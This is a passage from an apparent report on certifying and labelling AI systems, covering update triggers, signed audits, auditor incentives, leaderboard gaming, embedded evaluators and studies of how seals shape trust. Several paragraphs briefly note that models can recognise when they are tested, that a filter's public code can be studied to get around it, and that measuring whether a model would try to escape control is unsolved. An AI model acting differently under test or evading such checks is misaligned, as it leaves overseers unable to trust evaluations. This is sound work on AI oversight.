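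Abraham and Bucknall object that terms like this rarely come with clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models do set a numerical threshold, but it is based on the computing power used for further training. Training on 3,000 short conversations takes very little computing power, so this threshold would probably miss the privacy failures that Goel and colleagues found. It would also miss a change that gives an email assistant permission to send emails.

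Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- A large change in abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable shift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component, such as a filter, tool or system prompt, would require public disclosure within a set time.

The second trigger needs a measure of change, and *RADE* (2026) offers a simple one:

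D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcomes are broad categories, such as answering, refusing or asking a human. Both versions might refuse 980 of 1,000 harmful requests, but the new one might answer 15 that the old one refused and refuse 15 that the old one answered. The refusal rate would be the same, but D would be 3 per cent, and testers would know which 30 requests to examine. They should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change through random variation alone. D can't detect a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both count as answering.

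The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. The maker of an eye-disease detector could, for example, promise to retrain it on more photographs from the same camera and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as before. This works because the detector has one task and a known measure of success. The developer of a general-purpose assistant would struggle to list everything that an update might damage.

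Customers can partly protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that block an update until it passes the customer's own safety and performance tests. But this only works if the old version is still available. Terms of service are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have clauses that could be read as doing so.

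### A six-month certificate for a monthly product

Suppose certification takes six months and the vendor updates its product every month. The certifier tests version 1 in January and issues the label in July, when customers are using version 7. If the label lasts a year, customers will be using version 19 when it expires.

If each update has an independent 5 per cent chance of pushing the product below the standard, and nobody repairs the damage, the product has a 74 per cent chance of still meeting the standard when the label appears (0.95 to the sixth power) and a 40 per cent chance when the label expires.

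If the certifier started a new assessment every month, it would have six under way at once, and each label would still be six versions old when it appeared. The vendor could keep selling version 1 instead, but its customers would wait months for improvements and security fixes. A faster process helps more, since AIUC-1's usual four to eight weeks would leave the label one or two versions behind.

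It would probably be best for auditors to review the company's procedures once a year, since those change slowly, and for a computer to test every update before release. With the earlier pass mark of 1 per cent, the automatic test might use 5,000 prompts and allow 38 failures. The certifier would need to replace many of the prompts regularly, because a vendor that takes the same test every month will learn to pass it. The certifier would also need to be willing to suspend the label as soon as an update failed.

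### Proving which model took a test

Secure hardware can solve part of the problem. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring program.
2. The sealed area starts up with published software. The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of that software, so that everyone can check that nobody has altered it.
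3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted. Neither can see the other's material.
4. The software runs the test and produces a score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement, which ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The software publishes this statement in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed area, the software checks its hash against the log. The customer receives each answer with a signed statement that it came from the model with that score.

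This would stop a vendor from testing one model and selling another, and would also catch honest mix-ups. But generating 100,000 tokens in the prototype cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in security could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price.

Customers still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into such hardware before. The method also allows a developer to test a compressed model and deploy the full one. The hardware can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51 per cent on a general knowledge test and the full model scored 59 per cent.

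Above all, the signatures can't show that the test was good. A signed score from a test with a faulty answer key is still wrong. Signed results from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 would have been genuine, but they would have predicted the incidents of July 2026 no better than unsigned ones.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used similar hardware to let users verify that an agent's answer had passed through a safety filter. The proof worked, and the researchers detected every attempt to tamper with it. But one filter they tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study the filter's public code and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

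### Labels that vary with the user

Two people can also face different risks from exactly the same system. A chatbot's diet advice may be harmless to most users but dangerous to somebody with an eating disorder. Judd and McGregor, in *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, proposed in 2024 that labels should change with the user's circumstances. They work at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, and their method has four steps:

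1. Identify the hazards of a particular use, including harms that have already happened.
2. Build tests that estimate how likely or how severe each harm is.
3. Have experts combine the estimates into a full set of statistics about the system.
4. Condense those statistics into several short labels for different users, and check in experiments whether people who read them make better decisions and draw correct conclusions.

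To assess a program that screens job applications, for instance, assessors would submit identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups and measure the difference in scores, rather than ask whether the program is "fair". Automated tests would keep the labels up to date as systems changed.

The proposal outlined work in progress and reported no results, and it would need a great deal of testing. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, but if testers divide those trials equally among 30 kinds of user, the limit for each kind is about 3 per cent. Privacy is another difficulty, because somebody with an eating disorder may not want to tell a label's publisher about it. The publisher could instead let readers choose from a list of warnings without recording their choice.

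Labels that vary with a product's settings would be easier to produce. An email assistant's settings already record whether it has permission to send, so it could show one label for drafting and another when the user turns on sending.

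## Who certifies, and what they check

Even a good test, repeated after every update, helps buyers only if the certifier runs it properly and reports the result honestly. The vendor usually chooses and pays the certifier, so a strict certifier risks losing business to a lenient one.

Suppose a certifier earns a $50,000 fee only if it grants the certificate, and would lose $10 million in future business if it were caught knowingly passing a bad product. It then expects to profit from passing one whenever the chance of being caught is below 1 in 200. A chance that low is plausible for a product whose failures are rare or hard to trace back to an audit.

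Even if every certifier is honest, a vendor can improve its chance of getting a certificate by trying several. In the earlier example, a chatbot that gives harmful answers 1.5 per cent of the time had a 12 per cent chance of passing a 1,000-prompt test that allowed ten failures. If its vendor goes to five certifiers in turn, each using fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes it is 47 per cent. Buyers would see the certificate but not the refusals, unless certifiers had to publish those as well.

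AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents, also sells insurance. This could make it certify more carefully, since it may have to pay if an agent it has certified and insured causes damage. But the incentive applies only to vendors who buy the insurance, and only to the kinds of harm the policy covers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial there with 473 factories, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the control group, factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 factories, the researchers changed the rules:

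- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

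The conflict of interest is the same when an AI vendor chooses and pays its certifier. However, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their trial can't show how much a central fund would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements are also harder to arrange for AI. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second tester could rerun an AI certifier's prompts and catch an invented score, but the certifier could please its client without inventing anything, by choosing easier prompts, a more lenient AI judge or a narrower definition of harm.

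### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman checked whether the sites that bought them deserved more trust. He looked up more than 500,000 popular sites in the records of SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically by signing up with new email addresses to measure the resulting spam and by downloading programs to check for spyware. By SiteAdvisor's standards, 5.4 per cent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

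His explanation is adverse selection. A seal is most valuable to a site that people have reason to distrust, so if the requirements are easy to meet, untrustworthy sites apply. The Better Business Bureau's competing privacy seal had stricter requirements, and sites that held it were slightly more trustworthy than average.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped, between 2006 and 2013, more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The company settled for only $200,000.

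Any AI label with lax requirements could attract bad applicants in the same way, and the earlier example of 100 chatbots showed how much the mix of applicants matters. But Edelman's figures need some care, because about 95 per cent of the sealed sites were fine and TRUSTe certified privacy practices, which only partly overlap with spam and spyware. A company such as UiPath, which sells to banks that have their own security reviewers, probably has better reasons to seek a certificate than a spammer had. Researchers could check whether AI labels attract bad applicants by running the same tests on agents with and without a label.

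### Apple's self-declared labels

No outside body certifies the privacy labels in Apple's App Store. Since December 2020, developers have filled in a form about the data their apps collect, and Apple displays the answers with a notice that it has not verified them.

In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared these labels with what the apps did. They found 373 apps whose developers claimed to collect no data. Of these, 80 per cent contained at least one piece of tracking software, and 69 per cent contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran. Some of those labels may have been accurate, because Apple exempts some kinds of data from the form. The labels were also slightly informative, since both figures were higher, at 94 and 92 per cent, among apps whose developers admitted to collecting data.

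Some of the errors were probably honest. Tianshi Li and colleagues watched 12 developers fill in the form and found that some misunderstood Apple's definitions or did not know what other companies' code inside their apps was doing. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model could easily have the same problem.

Self-declaration will also be the normal route to the EU's CE marking for high-risk AI. The AI Act gives providers stronger reasons to be accurate, since national authorities can demand their documents and fine them for false information. However, outsiders cannot see whether an AI company's development process matched its paperwork, whereas anyone with the right software can watch an app's internet traffic, as Kollnig's team did.

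### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE marking. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and the design of the implants. PIP then filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors found out in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

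TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. The certifier never examined PIP's business records, which could have shown how little medical gel the company was buying, and never ordered a test of the implants.

Women who sued TÜV Rheinland then spent years in court. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or check business records, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU has since tightened its medical device rules, which now require notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product.

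An AI vendor could do something similar by showing the auditor one configuration and selling another. An announced visit is also much like a test that a model recognises as a test. AI buyers are better off in one respect, because a certifier can open an ordinary customer account and test the chatbot on any day, whereas the gel in an implant is hard to check once it is inside a patient. Surprise tests would still miss faults that show up only in rare conversations, and a dishonest provider could try to recognise the auditor's questions.

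### Certified management and certified products

Patients could not tell from TÜV Rheinland's approval of PIP's quality system what gel was in a particular implant. Buyers of AI can likewise mistake certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for an organisation's AI management system, for a check of a particular AI product.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask a company whether it has a rule for testing chatbots before release, who is responsible for it, and whether records show that staff followed it. In principle, the company could decide that a harmful-answer rate of 10 per cent is acceptable, record that limit, test every chatbot against it and keep its certificate. A good auditor might question the 10 per cent, but the standard sets no maximum. To certify the chatbot itself, someone would have to set a limit and measure the chatbot's failure rate.

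ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, includes a rule to prevent this confusion. Certified clients may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that people might take as a claim about the product. The rule is easy to apply to packaged goods, but harder to apply to a chatbot, which has no packaging and may be offered on a web page that shows the mark right next to the button for trying it.

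In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues describe the same gap as one between process audits, which examine a company's governance, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the system. They propose doing both, since each gives an incomplete picture, and wrote interview questions, a scoring rubric and a report template for outside assessors. They tried these on a tool that tags business documents and on one that allocates housing assistance, and also interviewed six experts. They call the results early evidence and do not claim that a good process causes good outcomes, which would take long studies across many industries to prove.

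There is some evidence for such a link outside AI. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), studied more than 3,000 US industrial sites and concluded that those with ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, cut their air pollution more than those without it. So a management certificate may be a mildly good sign. But an average effect across thousands of sites doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular chatbot is safe for patients to use.

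### The UK roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) is about the companies that check AI systems. The market had an estimated 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but officials could not tell how good its services were. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

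The government put the certification of AI products outside the scope of this work and considered three other ways to improve quality:

- certifying or registering the people who do the checking
- certifying the processes they use, such as a bias audit
- accrediting the firms they work for

It chose to begin with the people because officials thought the market too immature for the other two. They warned that certifying assurance processes risked "inferring consensus where it does not exist". The bias benchmarks described earlier support this worry. Tests with the same name often gave inconsistent results, so if one of them earned an official mark, buyers would wrongly assume that specialists had agreed on it. Certification would also make it harder for firms to switch to a better method. Under Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months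 to a year on average.

The roadmap also describes a problem of access. Assessors may need training data, the model itself or records of how a company manages it. Clients are often reluctant to share these because of commercial secrets, or don't know what an assessor needs, and an assessor without access can check only what the client hands over.

The government promised a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. UKAS was then running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has since adopted the European standard EN 18286 as a British standard, which gives certifiers more requirements to check, but like those in ISO/IEC 42001, they apply to organisations. None of these steps creates a certificate for AI products.

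### Choosing which results to publish

A vendor can also mislead buyers with genuine results by running many tests and publishing only the best. The clearest evidence of this in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores similar to chess ratings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of them at the AI company Cohere, examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some large companies could test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the contest data, which developers can use to tune their models to voters' tastes.

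Even without tuning, testing many versions raises the best score through luck. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring version will appear about 20 points better than it is, on average. Singh and colleagues saw random error in practice when they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model and the scores differed by 17 points.

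The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could test as many versions as it wanted, which helps developers find the one people like best. They added that a lucky score does not last, because people keep voting after a model is released. They also disputed several of the paper's figures, including its estimate of how much of the data concerned open models.

New votes correct for luck, which suggests that certifiers should retest whichever version the vendor picks on new prompts before issuing the label. But new votes can't correct for a developer tuning its model to please voters, and they don't help if the company releases a different version. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, but the version Meta had released came 32nd.

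Chatbot Arena measures popularity, so none of this is direct evidence about safety labels. But a vendor that privately tests its agent on ten safety benchmarks and advertises the best two results does much the same thing. Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register trials before they start, and a certifier could require vendors to register every attempt.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

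In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators write reports, not certificates, but a certifier of advanced AI would probably need similar access.

Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company that built it long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and models can recognise when they are being tested. These are good reasons, although Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

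Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying for the work even though it acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs and rules out owning shares in the company under evaluation, but a large customer without shares may still have a business relationship to protect.

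The October update also announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms of access vary by company and by evaluator. The following table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI. It draws on METR's description, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

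| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within agreed categories, and decides what falls into those categories | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
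| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto over findings | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report without redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people over four months. Apollo may also explain publicly the conditions it worked under.

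OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms broke Altman's promise.

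Publication was the hardest part to negotiate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies' leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but in private talks the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Their worry about trade secrets has some basis, but facts that are valuable to a competitor can also be essential to judging a risk.

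In the first major report under Anthropic's terms, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, reported no further redactions that were important to its conclusions, except where noted.

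Readers of the November report must therefore largely take METR's word for its conclusion, much as readers of a label take the certifier's. They still know more than they would from an ordinary certificate, because METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

Some critics doubt that METR can play this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that its people are too close to those they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. METR has never claimed to be an auditor in that sense, and the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denies any intention to claim that METR provides "meaningful oversight or accountability".

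Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. An accountant checks a company's figures against settled standards, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, even an evaluator with complete access and no conflict of interest could offer only an informed opinion. That makes it more important to publish the evidence, so that other researchers can dispute the opinion.

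These arrangements change less than they seem to when compared with the Gujarat trial. The companies still choose their evaluators, no central fund pays the evaluators, and nobody repeats a random sample of their work. METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but they still need the companies' permission to come back. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December a form of government support that would address who pays such evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

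## How labels change people's trust and reliance

Even an accurate label can mislead people who read too much into it, and it doesn't help people who ignore it. Psychologists have run a fair number of experiments on how AI labels affect the people who see them.

Much of this research builds on *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. They defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could come to harm. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, over-trust when it exceeds that, and under-trust when it falls short. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) explain that people who overestimate a system may watch it less carefully, while those who underestimate it may disregard correct answers.

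Two more of Lee and See's terms are useful for thinking about labels. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in ability. If ten chatbots range from poor to excellent and all have the same seal, people may trust them about equally, which is too much or too little trust for most of them even if the average level is right. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An office manager who lets an agent read invoices but not approve payments has specific trust. That trust becomes less specific if the manager notices a seal and lets the agent do both.

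### Stated trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I can depend on the advisor". Reliance is what people do, for example whether a doctor accepts an AI system's diagnosis. The two are connected, but *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) points out that people can rely on a system they trust very little or not at all. A clerk may have to use a program because it is the only one the employer has bought. In an experiment on investment advice, described below, people's stated trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much money they handed over.

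Researchers can also compare people's decisions to accept or reject an AI system's answers with the correct answers. Suppose the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts every answer, so she gets 80 right too. Ben accepts 70 of the 80 correct answers and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so he gets 85 right.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (share of wrong advice followed) | 100% | 25% |
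| Under-reliance (share of correct advice rejected) | 0% | 12.5% |
| Final answers right, out of 100 | 80 | 85 |

Ben does better than the AI system because he often notices when it is wrong. A seal can't help him do this because it doesn't show which 20 answers are wrong. If a seal makes Ben accept more advice, whether right or wrong, it reduces his under-reliance but increases his over-reliance.

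### Seals on imaginary products

Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss residents for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, one of the first studies of AI seals. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the increase was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about a system's performance were harder to address.

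*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems, except that people who trusted the institution that issued the seal also trusted the system more.

The largest effects come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a seal for trustworthy AI, either plain or with a list of seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third experiment added other imaginary systems, including one that recommends music.

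The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a seal than without one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Seal | Trust in the system's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people, mostly in Germany) | Plain | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 (232 people, mostly in Germany) | Plain | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | With seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
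| 3 (846 people, nearly all in the UK) | With seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The third experiment is the best guide to how the general public would respond, because the researchers matched its sample to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. They recruited participants for the first two through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, the seal raised the average intention to use the system only from 3.40 to 4.04, or from slightly unwilling to neutral.

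De Almeida and colleagues' experiments show that seals raise people's trust, but they don't support their conclusion that labels are an effective way of communicating trustworthiness. MyJob does not exist, and participants had no information about how well it chose candidates, so the seal would have raised trust just as much if MyJob had chosen them badly. A seal informs people only if it raises their trust more for good systems than for bad ones. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about research on AI systems that explain their answers. They say studies often judge calibration from general trust ratings without comparing them to objective evidence of performance.

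Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a red, yellow or green traffic-light label that supposedly showed how far they met seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random. People trusted the products with better colours more, were keener to use them and would pay more for them. Vague advertising slogans on the same products made no difference.

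People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded more strongly to the colours, though Pfeuffer is cautious about this result. If the result holds, knowing about AI offers little protection against a meaningless label. That makes sense, because experts looking at a picture of a fridge also have no other information to judge it by.

Pfeuffer calls for compulsory labels with several coloured levels, so that people can calibrate their trust. But Pfeuffer thinks that sufficient objective criteria for assigning the levels don't yet exist, and deliberately set no thresholds for the colours. Until good criteria exist, a compulsory label would lead people to base their trust on colours that might not reflect how trustworthy a system is.

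In the UK experiment, the seal also raised trust about as much for systems that decide on jobs and university places as for systems that recommend songs and television series, which conflicts with what Scharowski et al. found. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may assume the certifier has already taken the risks into account. That assumption would often be wrong for a certificate of good management, which may involve no test of the product.

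### Why the results disagree

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Three groups got an AI adviser called FinBot. The first group heard nothing about quality checks, the second heard that the inspection company TÜV had certified FinBot, and the third heard that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser.

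| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no checks mentioned | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in investment between the three versions of FinBot were not statistically significant. The paper's title raises the possibility that verification is decisive for how people invest, because the median investment was higher in the verified group. On average, people gave the verified FinBot about €4,300 more than the unchecked one, but the 95 per cent range for that difference runs from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. A moderate effect is possible, but this study doesn't establish one.

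The result for trust is firmer. The same kind of calculation rules out an increase of more than about 0.1 points, or 3 per cent of the length of the scale, for either certification or verification. In the large UK experiment, the seal raised trust in the system's competence by 13 per cent of its scale. So the two studies conflict, and the German one was not too small to detect an effect of that size.

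One possible reason is the wording. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria proposed by the European Commission's advisers. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that TÜV's certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This disclaimer may have cancelled much of the seal's effect. If so, stating a certificate's limits would reduce sales, and vendors would have a reason to leave them out. Neither team tested the disclaimer on its own, so this is only a guess.

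Trust in the issuer probably matters too, given what Wischnewski and colleagues found in 2024. But if that trust explained the results, TÜV's seal should have done better, because TÜV is well known in Germany for inspecting cars, while de Almeida and colleagues used an unnamed foundation.

A third idea is that seals help only when people start out suspicious. Tausch and colleagues cite 2020 research by Adam and colleagues, who proposed a "trust tipping point" above which a label adds nothing. This can't explain why these two studies conflict, because trust without a seal was about 54 per cent of the way up the scale in both.

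Recruitment might explain some of the very large effects. The same seven-principle seal raised trust in competence by 2.63 points among people the researchers recruited through social media, but by 0.79 points in the representative UK sample. People who answer a researcher's personal message may be more eager to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

These studies also measured ratings, intentions and imaginary investments. A bank that buys an AI agent will probably run its own trials and negotiate a contract, so a seal may affect it less than it affects someone who has only a paragraph of text to judge by. But the seal could affect the bank more if its purchasing department accepts only certified vendors.

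### Products without a label

Labels can change how people see unlabelled products. In the UK experiment, each participant rated two systems, and half saw a seal on one of them. They rated the competence of the other, unlabelled system 0.30 points lower than people who had seen no seal, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. Their trust in its goodwill and integrity was only 0.13 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

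The effect was small, but the unlabelled system itself had not changed. A small company with a good product might lose customers this way only because it couldn't afford an audit.

Pfeuffer, by contrast, found that people rated products with no light about the same as products with a yellow one. The two results can be reconciled because de Almeida and colleagues explicitly stated that the unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", whereas Pfeuffer's products had an empty space where the light would have been. Pfeuffer's design is closer to real shopping, since few vendors advertise that they have no certificate.

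If people treat a missing label as a yellow light, a company whose product would get a red light does better by leaving the label off. According to *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), voluntary disclosure is often incomplete because sellers choose what to disclose, delay bad news or bury it in complicated documents. Sellers of unhealthy food, for instance, often leave off the nutrition labels that sellers of healthy food tend to print voluntarily. Economists used to expect fuller disclosure, arguing that the best sellers would reveal their quality, the next best would follow, and buyers would soon conclude that anyone who stayed silent had something to hide. Sellers' selective disclosure is a better argument for compulsory labels than people's response to colours, though both arguments depend on the labels being right.

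### When a certified system makes mistakes

After people buy a product, their experience with it may confirm or contradict its seal. Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues tested this in 2026.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a study summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, reports that 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system varied from person to person in whether it had a certificate and whether it was reliable.

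Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 points, compared with 3.19 without a certificate) and reported being slightly less vigilant (3.67, compared with 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer directly affected either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most.

The certificate did affect trust indirectly. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. A vendor that gets a certificate for a weak product may therefore lose people's trust once they use it.

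More surprisingly, people who used an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it had a certificate. Researchers call this measure relative AI reliance, usually defined as the share of cases in which someone who first got the answer wrong switches to the AI system's correct answer. A certificate can therefore reduce under-reliance even on a poor system, perhaps because it makes people less quick to dismiss the system after a few mistakes. But appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, and OwnYourAI reports no benefit there.

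Encouragingly, users' experience can override a seal within one experiment, but only if they see the errors. A patient whom an eye-screening system wrongly clears may not find out for years. Rare failures are just as hard to notice because most users will never encounter one. Experience will therefore hardly ever correct a bad label when failures are rare or slow to surface, and these are the failures people most need a certifier to find.

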